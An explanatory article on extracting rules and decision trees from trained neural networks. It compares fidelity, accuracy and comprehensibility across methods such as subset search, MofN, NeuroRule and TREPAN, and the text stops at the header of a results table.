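# Fidelity versus comprehensibility in extracting rules from trained neural networks

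## What is rule extraction, and how is an extracted rule set judged?

Rule extraction means producing IF-THEN rules or a decision tree that people can read to understand what a trained neural network does, without changing the network. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), defined the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that is comprehensible "yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". Much of the later literature is about how hard it is to achieve both at once.

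Rule extraction is older than most work on explaining AI. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and dated the first method to 1988. They found that work surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived once deep networks made the problem pressing again.

### Units, rules and trees

A neural network is made of simple units that each multiply several input numbers by weights, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. The simplest unit outputs 1 (it "fires") if the total exceeds the threshold, and 0 otherwise. Most networks use a smoothed version of that step, so that training can adjust the weights a little at a time. Networks usually also have one or more hidden layers of units between the inputs and the output units, which recombine the inputs before the final decision. Without a hidden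 layer, a network of threshold units can only separate its classes with a flat boundary, such as a straight line when there are two inputs.

For example, a single unit might have five inputs, x1 to x5, each either on (1) or off (0). If all five weights are 1 and the threshold is 2.5, the unit fires when at least three inputs are on. There are several ways to write down what this unit does.

An IF-THEN rule has a premise and a conclusion. The premise is a conjunction of conditions called terms. "IF x1 and x2 and x3 are on THEN fire" is a correct rule for this unit, because the two inputs it leaves out can only raise the total. Removing any of these three terms makes the rule false for some inputs. There are ten ways to pick three inputs out of five, so a complete description takes ten such rules, plus a default of "otherwise, do not fire".

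A decision tree describes the same behaviour with a sequence of tests. Each internal node applies a test, usually of one input's value, and the result determines which branch the case follows until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A tree for the five-input unit can test the inputs in order and stop as soon as three are on or three are off. That tree has 19 internal nodes. No exact tree with single-input tests is smaller, because the inputs are interchangeable and so changing the order of the tests saves nothing.

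The third form is the m-of-n rule, which fires when at least m of its n listed conditions hold. A single rule of this form, 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, x4, x5}, describes the whole unit.

The weights also affect how many plain rules are needed to describe a unit. Craven gives another five-input example, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a threshold of 9, that three plain rules describe exactly: x1 and x2 and x3; x1 and x2 and not x5; x1 and x3 and not x5. The unit can't activate without x1, and x4 has no effect because its weight is zero. Equal weights are harder to describe with plain rules because every combination of three inputs has the same effect and each needs its own rule.

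Craven also points out that a finite set of rules can exactly describe any network with discrete inputs and discrete output classes. At worst, the set needs one rule for every possible input, which means 32 rules for five binary inputs and over a billion for thirty. The difficulty with a perfectly faithful description of such a network is therefore its length.

### Why people wanted rules

Craven's reason for extracting rules from a network, rather than learning a decision tree directly from the data, was that on some problems networks predicted better than the symbolic methods of the day. But nobody could read the networks. A typical network of the time already had hundreds or thousands of weights, the effect of one input could depend on the values of several others, and a concept meaningful to a doctor or a biologist might be spread across many hidden units.

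Users compared neural networks with expert systems, programs that reason from hand-written rules and can list the rules they used. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field's origin to Stephen Gallant's "connectionist expert systems" of 1988, which used a network as the knowledge base and needed some way to explain the network's inferences. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, open by warning that without some capacity for explanation, trained networks might never reach their full potential.

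Joachim Diederich, one of the three, later restated their reasons in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* (Diederich, 2008). Users wanted explanations, and operators in safety-critical fields such as air traffic control, power plants and surgery needed to find the regions where a system might decide badly. An experienced person reading the rules might also foresee failures that the usual tests had missed because the data set was small or unrepresentative. Medicine came up often because people place their trust in diagnostic programs. Rules could also aid scientific discovery by revealing a relationship that a network had picked up from the data but no one had noticed. Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, for instance, extracted rules from networks trained on molecular biology problems and reported that experts could understand them.

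Extraction methods tend to generate many rules with many terms, and in Diederich's judgement rule sets of that size offer little or no explanation. Experience with expert systems had already shown that a trace through a badly organised rule base, with perhaps hundreds of premises per rule, explains very little.

### The 1995 taxonomy

In their 1995 survey, Andrews and colleagues classified extraction methods along five dimensions: the kind of rule a method produces, how much it uses the network's internal structure, the quality of its rules, whether it needs a special architecture or training procedure, and how much computation it takes. Later surveys mostly kept the second dimension, which Andrews and colleagues called translucency and divided into three categories.

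A decompositional method extracts rules from a network's individual units. For each hidden and output unit, it produces rules for when the unit fires, based on the units feeding into it. It then combines these rules until they relate the network's inputs directly to its outputs. For the five-input unit, the method uses the weights and threshold to list the input combinations whose weighted sum exceeds the threshold.

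A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box. It runs inputs through the network, then trains an ordinary rule or tree learner on those inputs, using the network's outputs as the correct labels. It can try all 32 combinations of five binary inputs, but with fifty inputs it has to sample, and the resulting rules or tree depend on the sample.

An eclectic method combines the two. It typically examines the units inside the network but writes rules that map inputs directly to outputs.

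The boundaries between the three categories are not sharp. Zhou classifies a 1994 algorithm by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik as eclectic, while Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, credit the same 1994 paper with introducing the pedagogical approach. Zhou also classifies validity interval analysis as pedagogical, even though it checks each candidate rule by propagating ranges of activation through the network's layers, which a true black box would not allow. The categories are best taken as a rough guide to what a method needs access to.

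### Fidelity and accuracy

The 1995 survey proposed judging extracted rules by four criteria: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Consistency, which gets the least attention, means that rules extracted after different training runs classify new cases the same way. Fidelity and accuracy get the most attention, and people confuse them with each other.

Write f(x) for the network's output on an input x, and R(x) for the output of the rules. Fidelity is the probability that the two agree:

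F(R) = Pr[R(x) = f(x)],

where x comes from a stated distribution of inputs. Accuracy compares the rules with the correct answer y instead, so A(R) = Pr[R(x) = y]. In practice researchers estimate both by counting agreements on a test set.

If all 32 input combinations of the five-input unit are equally likely, a one-node tree that fires whenever x1 is on agrees with the unit on 22 of them, a fidelity of 68.75%. Adding a test of x2 on both branches does not raise fidelity. A five-node tree can compute the majority of x1, x2 and x3, which agrees with the unit on 26 combinations, or 81.25%. Reaching 100% takes 19 nodes, so correcting the last six combinations adds 14 nodes, an average of between two and three per combination.

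Those percentages depend on the uniform input distribution as much as on the trees, so a fidelity figure means very little unless the distribution is given. If each input is instead on with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the unit fires 99.1% of the time. A "tree" with no nodes, which always outputs "fire", then has a fidelity of 99.1%, compared with 50% on uniform inputs.

Choosing the distribution is harder when the network controls something, because its outputs then affect which inputs come next. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, distinguishes fidelity in the situations the network meets when it is in control from fidelity in those the extracted tree would meet if it were in control. He recalls experiments with driving controllers in which the largest trees matched more than 99.9% of decisions on unseen test data, but medium-sized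 trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Small disagreements could carry the car into situations that the test data hardly covered.

Fidelity and accuracy are different quantities, but simple arithmetic connects them. If the rules agree with the network on some input, and the network is right about that input, then the rules are right too. So the rules can be wrong only where they disagree with the network or where the network is itself wrong, and their error rate is at most the sum of those two rates:

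1 − A(R) ≤ (1 − F(R)) + (1 − A(f)).

Rearranged, this gives a floor under the accuracy of the rules:

A(R) ≥ A(f) + F(R) − 1.

If a network is 90% accurate and a rule set has 95% fidelity to it, both measured on the same distribution, the rules must be between 85% and 95% accurate. They are 85% accurate if the network was right on every input where the two disagree. If the rules correct one of the network's errors in every disagreement, they are 95% accurate, which is better than the network.

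The same reasoning works with the roles exchanged. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) bounds the error of a hard-to-analyse model by the error of a simpler surrogate plus the rate at which the two disagree, with an allowance for estimating that rate from a finite sample. Knowing the accuracy of both models gives a weaker guarantee about fidelity, since a network and a rule set that are each 90% accurate might agree on only 80% of inputs. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, reported that their rules "closely reproduce the accuracy" of the source network. This was a good result about accuracy, but it does not on its own establish that the rules and the network erred on the same cases.

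High fidelity guarantees less about accuracy when a network predicts a number rather than a class. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. He measured fit with R², the share of variance that a model accounts for. The linear model had an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions, and the network had 0.87 against the true costs, but the linear model had only 0.67 against the true costs. A linear model fitted directly to the data had 0.78. Against the true costs, the model fitted to the network fell 0.33 short of a perfect R² of 1. This is much more than the sum of the other two shortfalls, 0.08 and 0.13, because squared errors can compound in a way that disagreements about class cannot.

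Zhou argued that an extraction method has to aim for either fidelity or accuracy, because on an input that the network gets wrong, a rule can't match both the network and the truth. Several research groups had found that their extracted rules were more accurate than the original network, and raising such rules to 100% fidelity would lower their accuracy to the network's level. Zhou therefore proposed dropping fidelity as a criterion when the goal is an accurate, readable replacement for the network, and dropping accuracy when the goal is to understand the network. Bewley agrees and sees no coherent compromise. Someone who intends to keep using the network should choose fidelity, since rules that correct the network's mistakes would hide them.

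### Measuring comprehensibility

Comprehensibility is how well a person can understand and use a rule set. Almost no one in this literature measures it directly. Researchers usually measure size instead, counting the rules and the terms per rule or, for trees, the internal nodes. Experiments with human readers are needed to test whether smaller rule sets and trees are easier to understand.

Even as measures of size, these counts can disagree. Diederich notes that one can rewrite a few long rules as many short ones, so a method can look good or bad depending on which count its designers report. Trees have a similar problem, because a single node may contain an m-of-n test. Craven therefore counted both internal nodes and references to input features. For the five-input unit, a tree with one 3-of-5 test has one internal node and five feature references, while the tree with single-input tests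 has 19 of each.

Counting rules and terms does not measure whether the terms mean anything to the reader. Diederich extracted rules from a support vector machine, another kind of opaque classifier, that identified the author of business news articles from word frequencies. The rule set was compact, with seven rules and 17 terms in all. One rule attributes an article to the target author if "market" is infrequent and "number" is frequent. A rule from a companion task, recognising an article's topic, combines eleven such conditions on separate words, including "oil" and "jordan". Diederich considers such rules hard to understand because they take individual words entirely out of context.

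Size and fidelity remain the standard measures. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) describes a method for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and reports its fidelity, the number of rules, their average length and the share of cases each rule covers. On Cora, a benchmark of scientific papers linked by citations, the method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, while an earlier method reached 78.6% with 318. A longer rule set therefore isn't necessarily more faithful. Any real conflict between fidelity and size would be in the best fidelity achievable at each size, which a comparison of two methods doesn't establish.

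The limit also depends on what the rules are allowed to express. The comparison below gives each description of the five-input unit and its fidelity on uniform inputs.

| Description | Size | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that tests x1 | 1 node | 68.75% |
| Tree for the majority of x1, x2 and x3 | 5 nodes | 81.25% |
| Exact tree with single-input tests | 19 nodes | 100% |
| Plain IF-THEN rules | 10 rules, 30 terms | 100% |
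| One 3-of-5 rule | 1 rule, 5 listed conditions | 100% |

The last row shows that the steep trade between fidelity and size in the three trees comes from restricting each test to one input, not from the unit itself. The unit's output depends on how many conditions hold, and plain rules can express this only by listing every combination that qualifies. A 6-of-11 rule, for example, expands into 462 plain rules. Craven therefore considered m-of-n rule sets often much more concise and comprehensible than their plain equivalents.

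El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a more expressive kind of rule, the oblique rule, whose conditions are linear inequalities over several inputs at once. Any single threshold unit, whatever its weights, can be written as one oblique rule, "IF the weighted sum exceeds the threshold THEN fire". For five equal weights, that rule is about as easy to read as the 3-of-5 rule. For forty unequal weights, it is still a single rule with perfect fidelity, but it only copies out the unit's weights, which people already could not read.

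## How do rules come out of a network's weights, and why do they multiply?

Between about 1988 and 2000, researchers developed decompositional methods to replace each unit's unreadable weights with plain conditions and then combine those conditions into rules for the whole network.

Most of these methods assume that every hidden and output unit is always either almost fully on or almost fully off, so a link carries either its whole weight or nothing. Extracting rules from a unit then means finding sets of incoming links whose weights push the unit over its threshold, whatever the other links carry.

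### Subset search

Craven's example unit has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 on inputs x1 to x5 and a threshold of 9. A subset search tries premises with one condition, then two, and so on. It checks each premise against the worst case, in which every helpful input the premise omits is off and every harmful one is on.

The premise "x1" alone has a worst-case total of 6 − 4 = 2, which is too low. No other weight is larger than x1's, so the search can skip the other single conditions. The best pairs reach only 6. Among the triples, "x1 and x2 and x3", "x1 and x2 and not x5" and "x1 and x3 and not x5" all reach 10 and become rules, while "x2 and x3 and not x5" reaches only 8. Every longer premise that works contains one of these three rules, so the search discards it.

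The signs of the weights reduce the number of premises to search. An input with a positive weight can only help the unit fire, so no premise needs to require that this input be off. That leaves two options per input, to include it or leave it out, instead of three. With 20 inputs, the number of possible premises falls from about 3.5 billion to about a million.

In *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, Fu (1991) presented a search of this kind, called KT, and tried it on detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. KT produces rules for a conclusion (confirming) and rules against it (disconfirming). According to Craven, Fu limited the number of conditions per rule and used units with a steep activation function, which suits the assumption that units are either on or off.

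Rules for an output unit are written in terms of hidden units, so a further step replaces each hidden unit with the rules for when it fires. In one of Craven's examples, the output fires if any of three hidden units does. One hidden unit fires on "x1 and x2", another on "x2 and x3 and x4", and the last on "x5" alone. Substitution gives three rules that go directly from inputs to output.

The number of rules multiplies when an output rule requires several hidden units to be active at once. Suppose it requires two 3-of-5 units, each with its own five inputs and therefore ten plain rules. Substituting those rules into the output rule gives 10 × 10 = 100 rules. Three such units give 1,000. Each additional hidden layer adds another round of substitution.

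Saito and Nakano's 1988 method skipped this step. Towell and Shavlik group it with Fu's, but Craven places it among the methods that relate a network's outputs directly to its inputs. As he describes it, Saito and Nakano searched over the network's inputs and tested each candidate premise on the whole network in two runs. In the first run, they switched on only the inputs that the premise required to be on. In the second, they also switched on the inputs that it required to be off. They accepted the rule if the network gave the class in question on the first run but not on the second. To shorten the search, they limited the number of conditions and tried only combinations that occurred in the training data.

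Two runs can't establish that a rule always holds. Suppose the class requires x1 to be on and x2, x3 and x4 to be off, and the search allows at most two "off" conditions. The candidate "x1 and not x2 and not x3" passes both runs because x4 is off in each of them, but it is wrong whenever x1 and x4 are on and x2 and x3 are off. Thrun's interval method, by contrast, can prove that a rule holds for every input it covers. Towell and Shavlik report that Saito and Nakano extracted more than 400 rules for just one of a network's 23 outputs, even with a cap of four conditions.

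The on-or-off assumption also causes errors. Suppose an output unit has a threshold of 3 and receives input from two hidden units, each with a weight of 4. If both hidden units have activations of 0.4, the total is 3.2 and the output unit fires. Rounding both activations to 0 makes the total 0, so rules based on the rounded values predict that it won't fire. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik found that the assumption held in their own trained networks. Craven thought it often failed elsewhere, because hidden units in ordinary networks frequently take intermediate values.

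### Ten of twenty

A unit might fire when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are on. Describing it exactly in plain rules takes 184,756 rules of 10 terms each, one for every way of choosing 10 inputs from 20.

None of those rules is redundant. If a case has exactly ten inputs on, a rule that covers it can only require inputs from among those ten to be on. If the rule required fewer, it would also cover a case with nine or fewer inputs on, where the unit stays off. So the rule must require all ten, which means it covers no other case with exactly ten inputs on. A straightforward subset search would also have to reject 431,909 smaller sets of inputs before finding its first rule. The m-of-n form describes the same unit with one rule, 10-of-20.

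Capping the number of terms per rule does not help here. No correct rule for firing has nine or fewer terms, so a search capped at nine finds none. As with the five-input unit, this happens because all the inputs have equal weight.

Rules multiply on smaller problems too. In one of the MONKS problems, a set of artificial tasks for comparing learning algorithms, an example belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Towell and Shavlik note that this takes 15 plain rules with six terms each. With m-of-n conditions, it takes one rule, which requires that at least two of the six conditions hold and excludes cases where three or more do.

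### The MofN algorithm

Towell and Shavlik wrote their own subset search, SUBSET, and noticed that its output often spelled out m-of-n concepts the long way. In one rule set, three rules encoded a 2-of-3 concept and another dozen approximated a 3-of-7 concept. Their MofN algorithm therefore looks for groups of interchangeable links. It has six steps:

1. Cluster the links into each unit by weight. Every link starts in its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging the two closest clusters until no pair is closer than 0.25.
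2. Set every weight in a cluster to the cluster's average.
3. Remove clusters that don't matter. Some can never change whether the total exceeds the threshold. For the rest, the algorithm runs the training examples through the network, switches off one cluster at a time, and removes any cluster whose absence never changes whether the unit is on.
4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights held fixed, since the earlier steps may have changed when the units fire.
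5. Write each unit as a single rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with the threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite the weighted count as m-of-n rules.

One of their examples is a unit with seven links, which fall into a cluster of four with weight 1.1 and a cluster of three with weight 6.1. One heavy link plus all four light ones add up to 10.5, and two heavy links add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between those totals, the light links never affect whether the unit activates, so the algorithm removes them and writes a 2-of-3 rule for the heavy links.

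The last step isn't always so tidy. Another of their examples is a rule that fires when

5.1 × (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 × (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10.

The algorithm rewrites this as three rules: two of {B, C, D, E}; one of {B, C, D, E} and two of {X, Y, Z}; or all of X, Y and Z. Written as plain conjunctions, these would become 6 + 12 + 1 = 19 rules. The algorithm keeps the weighted rule if removing the weights would take more than five rules.

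Clustering also makes the search much faster. SUBSET's running time grows exponentially with the number of links into a unit, while MofN's grows roughly with the cube of that number.

### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik compared the two algorithms on networks they had built from existing biological rules using KBANN, their earlier system. KBANN turns each conclusion in a rule set into a unit and gives large weights to the links the rules specify. It also adds low-weight links elsewhere so training can correct or extend the rules.

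One task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that initiate a gene's expression. The data were 106 sequences of 57 nucleotides, half of them promoters. The starting rules, taken from the biological literature, recognised none of the promoters and so classified half the sequences correctly. The other task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between DNA that a cell keeps and DNA that it cuts out when making a protein. It used 1,000 sequences in three classes, and the starting rules classified 61% of them correctly.

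SUBSET extracted an average of 322 rules with 1,582 terms for promoters, and 364 rules with 1,072 terms for splice junctions. Towell and Shavlik had capped the search to keep the sets to that size, and a closer match to the network would have taken many more rules. MofN's rule sets had fewer rules than the biologists' starting sets and about as many terms. On unseen sequences, the MofN rules did about as well as the networks themselves on both tasks, and significantly better than the SUBSET rules.

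The fidelity figures, which are for the training examples, favour MofN overall:

| Task and method | Overall fidelity | Fidelity where the network is right | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

(The promoter figures for MofN can't all be exact, since an overall rate can't be higher than both of the rates it combines.)

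So the smaller rule sets were also more faithful. Much of the apparent conflict between size and fidelity in the SUBSET results came from writing m-of-n concepts as plain conjunctions. Within a single rule language, though, the conflict remained. When Towell and Shavlik tightened SUBSET's caps to get a promoter rule set short enough to print, the resulting three dozen or so rules misclassified about a quarter of the training examples.

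The last column of the table, however, shows that the MofN rules usually disagreed with the network on the few training examples it misclassified. The promoter task has only two classes, so when the rules disagreed with a wrong network on that task, they gave the correct answer. The rules therefore failed to reproduce about nine in ten of the network's mistakes on the training data, despite an overall fidelity of 99%, and a reader would have learned very little from them about where the network goes wrong.

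Towell and Shavlik think that extraction removes some of the network's overfitting, its tendency to fit accidents of the training data. In earlier tests, their promoter rules were more accurate than the network, and that advantage disappeared when they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting. They also ran MofN on the MONKS problems, starting from deliberately corrupted rules. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, the extracted rules classified every possible example correctly with less training data than the network needed. The network's remaining errors came from chance correlations among low-weight links. MofN had removed those links, which improved accuracy but also discarded part of what the network was doing.

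The MofN rules are also harder to read than their number suggests. A network trained on all 106 promoter examples gave nine rules, and five of them are still weighted sums. One adds 3.8 for each match with one pattern of nucleotides and 3.0 for each match with a second, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and fires if the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky", but far easier to understand than the network's 3,000 links. They also acknowledge that their size comparison counts the rules before the final step, which can split one rule into several.

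### Why MofN needed networks built from rules

MofN works only if the weights into a unit fall into a few groups. A KBANN network starts with such groups, because the links that a rule requires get similar large weights and the rest get small ones. Training loosens these groups but usually doesn't destroy them. An ordinary network starts from random weights, and standard training doesn't push them into groups. Averaging widely scattered weights would change the unit's behaviour, and keeping them separate would leave a long weighted sum.

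KBANN networks also have named hidden units. The promoter network has one for "minus 10" and another for "minus 35", the two regions where a protein binds to the DNA. One extracted rule can require both regions and others can define each region separately, so there is no need to substitute one layer's rules into the next. This depends on the units keeping their meaning through training. Towell and Shavlik found that they usually did, but warned that a unit's meaning can shift a long way if the starting rules lack a concept the task requires. In an ordinary network, readers can't interpret a rule for "hidden unit 7" until they have worked out what the unit stands for. If a concept is spread across several units, even a correct rule for each unit may not reveal it. Craven adds that unit-by-unit rule sets tend to grow with the network, even if the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

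The choice of task probably also helped. A promoter works if enough bonds form between the DNA and the protein, and several combinations of sites can provide those bonds, which is close to an m-of-n rule. Towell and Shavlik suggested that MofN might be "ideally suited" to sequence problems like these and called for tests on a wider range of data.

### Pruning the network first

Rudy Setiono and Huan Liu instead shrank the network before extracting rules. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (1995), they reported rules comparable with those from decision trees in accuracy, number and length. A system they built with Hongjun Lu shows the procedure in detail.

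In *NeuroRule*, Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) generated 1,000 artificial records of people, with attributes such as age, salary and education. In their main example, whether a person belongs to group A depends on age and salary. People under 40 belong if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000, those aged 40 to 59 if they earn between 75,000 and 125,000, and those 60 and over if they earn between 25,000 and 75,000. The data included 5% random perturbation.

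They trained a network with 86 yes/no inputs and four hidden units, using a penalty that pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Then they repeatedly removed links and retrained for as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. By their count, 17 of the 386 links and three of the hidden units remained, and the pruned network classified 96.3% of the training records correctly.

Lu and colleagues then clustered each hidden unit's activations into a few typical values, a looser assumption than treating each unit as on or off, and checked that this did not reduce the network's accuracy. Two units needed three values and the other needed two, so the hidden layer had 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible states. The researchers listed the network's output for each state, wrote one set of rules for the states that led to group A and another for the inputs that produced those states, and combined the two sets. This gave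 four rules and a default, equivalent to the formula that had generated the data. C4.5rules, which learns rules directly from data using decision trees, produced 18 rules from the same records.

This result is impressive, but the problem was known to have a short, exact answer. A more complicated formula, which also involved education, gave five rules. On 10,000 new records, two of the five were always right when they assigned someone to group A, and the other three were right 92%, 89% and 78% of the time.

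Pruning also means that the rules are fitted to a different network from the original. Lu and colleagues say that their networks were more accurate before pruning, so pruning changed some of the answers. They report how often the pruned networks and the rules were correct, but not how often either agreed with the original networks, so readers can't tell how well the rules explain the originals.

Pruning also has to leave few hidden units, because each one multiplies the number of possible hidden states. Ten units with three values each have 59,049 possible states. Even after pruning, a single hidden unit can have too many inputs for its rules to be short. Setiono's *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (1997) handles this case by training a small extra network to predict the unit's typical values from its inputs, pruning that network, and repeating the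 process if necessary. Setiono described the resulting rule sets as "reasonably compact" on problems from molecular biology and signal processing.

These methods needed yes/no inputs, so continuous measurements first had to be divided into intervals. In *NeuroLinear*, Setiono and Liu removed that requirement by allowing oblique rules, whose conditions use weighted sums of the inputs. They trained a network to detect heart disease from the records of 297 patients and pruned it to two hidden units and ten links. It was 86% accurate on the training data and 80% on the test data. The extracted rule set matched both figures with two rules and a default. But the main condition in each rule uses a weighted sum of seven inputs, with coefficients such as 138.20 and −21.87.

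To make the rules readable, Setiono and Liu fixed the yes/no inputs and wrote out what remained for each combination. There are at least 24 combinations, so two rules become dozens. For one combination, the rule is "no heart disease if C4 + 21.87 × C10 ≤ 90.07", where C4 and C10 are two of the patient's measurements. For another, the limit is 53.95. The paper's list of attributes gives C4 a range of 94 to 200, and C10 is never negative. Neither rule can apply to a patient within those ranges, so the network predicts heart disease for every such patient in both groups. The rules are short and faithful to the pruned network, but a reader would have to check them against the data to notice that these two never apply.

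## How does TREPAN keep its trees small, and what does that cost?

Methods that read rules from a network's weights worked best on networks built or pruned to suit them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, a pedagogical method that avoids this limitation because it uses only the network's answers. It can therefore also describe a group of networks or a classifier that isn't a network. TREPAN produces a decision tree, and the user sets its maximum size in advance.

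### Querying the network

An ordinary tree learner such as C4.5 runs short of data as its tree grows. If 303 patients spread evenly over 16 branches, each branch has about 19 of them, which is very little to base the next test on. TREPAN can generate as many further inputs as it needs and use the network to label them. In this role, the network is called an oracle. The algorithm has seven steps:

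1. Run the training examples through the network and replace their labels with the network's answers.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf, and put that leaf in a queue.
3. Take from the queue the leaf where the tree has the most fidelity to gain.
4. Collect the training examples that reach this leaf, and add synthetic inputs until there are enough (at least 1,000 in the 1996 experiments).
5. Find a test that separates the network's answers well, and replace the leaf with this test and two new leaves.
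6. Put each new leaf in the queue, unless the network gives nearly all inputs there the same answer.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the queue is empty or the tree reaches its size limit.

A synthetic input must satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to its leaf. Within those limits, TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, according to how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features (the feature's marginal distribution). If the path requires an age over 50, for example, TREPAN draws an age from the over-50 part of the age distribution.

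Drawing inputs for a path that includes an m-of-n test takes more work, because inputs can satisfy the test in several ways. TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring the more likely ones, and enforces them until enough hold. Craven gives an example in which x1 is uniform between 0 and 1 and x2 is true half the time. The path requires x1 > 0.4 and at least one of "x1 < 0.6" and "x2 is true". Once x1 is above 0.4, these two conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, so TREPAN enforces "x1 < 0.6" with probability 2/5 and "x2 is true" with probability 3/5, then draws any values not yet determined. This shortcut distorts the sample, because both conditions hold in 40% of the inputs it produces but would hold in only 25% if TREPAN drew x1 and x2 independently and discarded the inputs that failed the path's tests.

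### What independent sampling does to the queries

Drawing features separately discards the correlations between them. Suppose half the patients in a data set are men and 4% of all patients are pregnant. Independent draws would make 2% of the synthetic patients pregnant men. The network has never seen such a case, and its answer doesn't matter in practice, but the tree still has to fit that answer.

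Craven acknowledged this limitation and tried to reduce it in his thesis. The later version of TREPAN re-estimates the distributions at a node from the training examples that reach it, if the new distributions differ significantly from those higher up the tree. Once the tree has split on sex, for instance, TREPAN would no longer generate examples of pregnant men. But on all six classification problems in the thesis, this refinement made almost no difference to fidelity.

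The choice of queries mattered more in his other comparisons. Drawing inputs uniformly from the whole input space gave considerably worse trees for diagnosing heart disease, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, and predicting the stress in English words (NETtalk). Using only the training examples, with no synthetic inputs, gave worse trees for heart disease, word stress and DNA promoters, and made little difference on two other problems. But for telephone faults, using only the training examples raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%. Many features in that problem depend on each other, and Craven concluded that sampling them independently had produced misleading queries. So more than half of the tree's disagreement with the network came from the way TREPAN generated inputs, and a larger tree would not have fixed that.

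### Which leaf to expand

Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead expands the leaf n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. Suppose 60% of inputs reach leaf A, where the tree matches the network 95% of the time, and 10% reach leaf B, where it matches 60% of the time. The scores are 0.03 for A and 0.04 for B, so TREPAN expands B.

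Each leaf's score is the share of all inputs that reach that leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the scores add up to 1 − F(R), the tree's total infidelity. Expanding a leaf can therefore raise fidelity by at most that leaf's score, though a single new test may raise it by much less.

Best-first growth produces a series of trees, each one test larger than the last, and the user can stop at any of them. Craven compared it with growing the tree one level at a time and found similar fidelity at similar sizes on all six problems.

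### Searching for m-of-n tests

TREPAN also keeps its trees small by using m-of-n tests at its nodes. It starts with the single condition that most reduces uncertainty about the network's answer, then tries adding conditions one at a time. Each addition either leaves m unchanged or raises it by one, so 2-of-{a, b} can become 2-of-{a, b, c} or 3-of-{a, b, c}.

This search can find the exact rule for the five-input unit that fires when at least three inputs are on. When all 32 input combinations are equally likely, the network's answer starts with one bit of uncertainty. The table shows one route the search can take and the reduction in uncertainty (the information gain) at each step.

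| Test | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| x1 | 0.10 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2} | 0.15 |
| 2-of-{x1, x2, x3} | 0.30 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, x4} | 0.42 |
| 3-of-{x1, x2, x3, x4, x5} | 1.00 |

Every step improves on the last, so a search that only accepts improvements can reach a one-node tree with perfect fidelity. A tree with single-input tests needs 19 nodes for the same fidelity.

The search can also start from the wrong test. If the network computes 2-of-{not x1, not x2, not x3}, then "x1" and "not x1" are equally informative as single tests, but only "not x1" leads to the exact rule. The thesis version therefore keeps the two best candidates at each step. It also rejects additions that don't significantly change how the test divides the inputs, because a long search can otherwise fit chance patterns in the sample.

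TREPAN doesn't let a feature appear in more than one m-of-n test on the same path. Without this restriction, finding an input that satisfies every test on the path could become a hard logic problem. The restriction also spares readers from working out how overlapping tests interact, but it rules out some trees that might have been more faithful to the network.

### The two stopping rules

A leaf stops growing when the network very probably gives at least 95% of the inputs there the same answer. Craven derives how many inputs TREPAN has to try. If all n inputs so far have received the same answer, the lower confidence limit on the true share is n/(n + z²), where z depends on the confidence required. Setting this limit equal to 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions, gives

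n = z²(1 − ε)/ε.

At 95% confidence, z is 1.645. With ε = 0.05, the formula gives 51.4, so 52 unanimous answers are enough. This rule limits disagreement at each finished leaf to about 5%, but only on the kind of inputs TREPAN generates.

The other stopping rule limits the size of the whole tree. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 internal nodes for every problem, the size of a full tree four tests deep. They chose this limit first and accepted whatever fidelity TREPAN could achieve within it. They expected some networks to need very large trees for a close match. With continuous inputs, an exact match may be impossible, because single-feature tests can only approximate a slanted boundary with a staircase of small steps.

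### Results on four problems

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognising DNA promoters, recognising protein-coding regions of DNA, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. They compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, which both learn directly from the data, though ID2-of-3 uses m-of-n tests. All figures are for unseen test cases.

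| Problem | TREPAN fidelity | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
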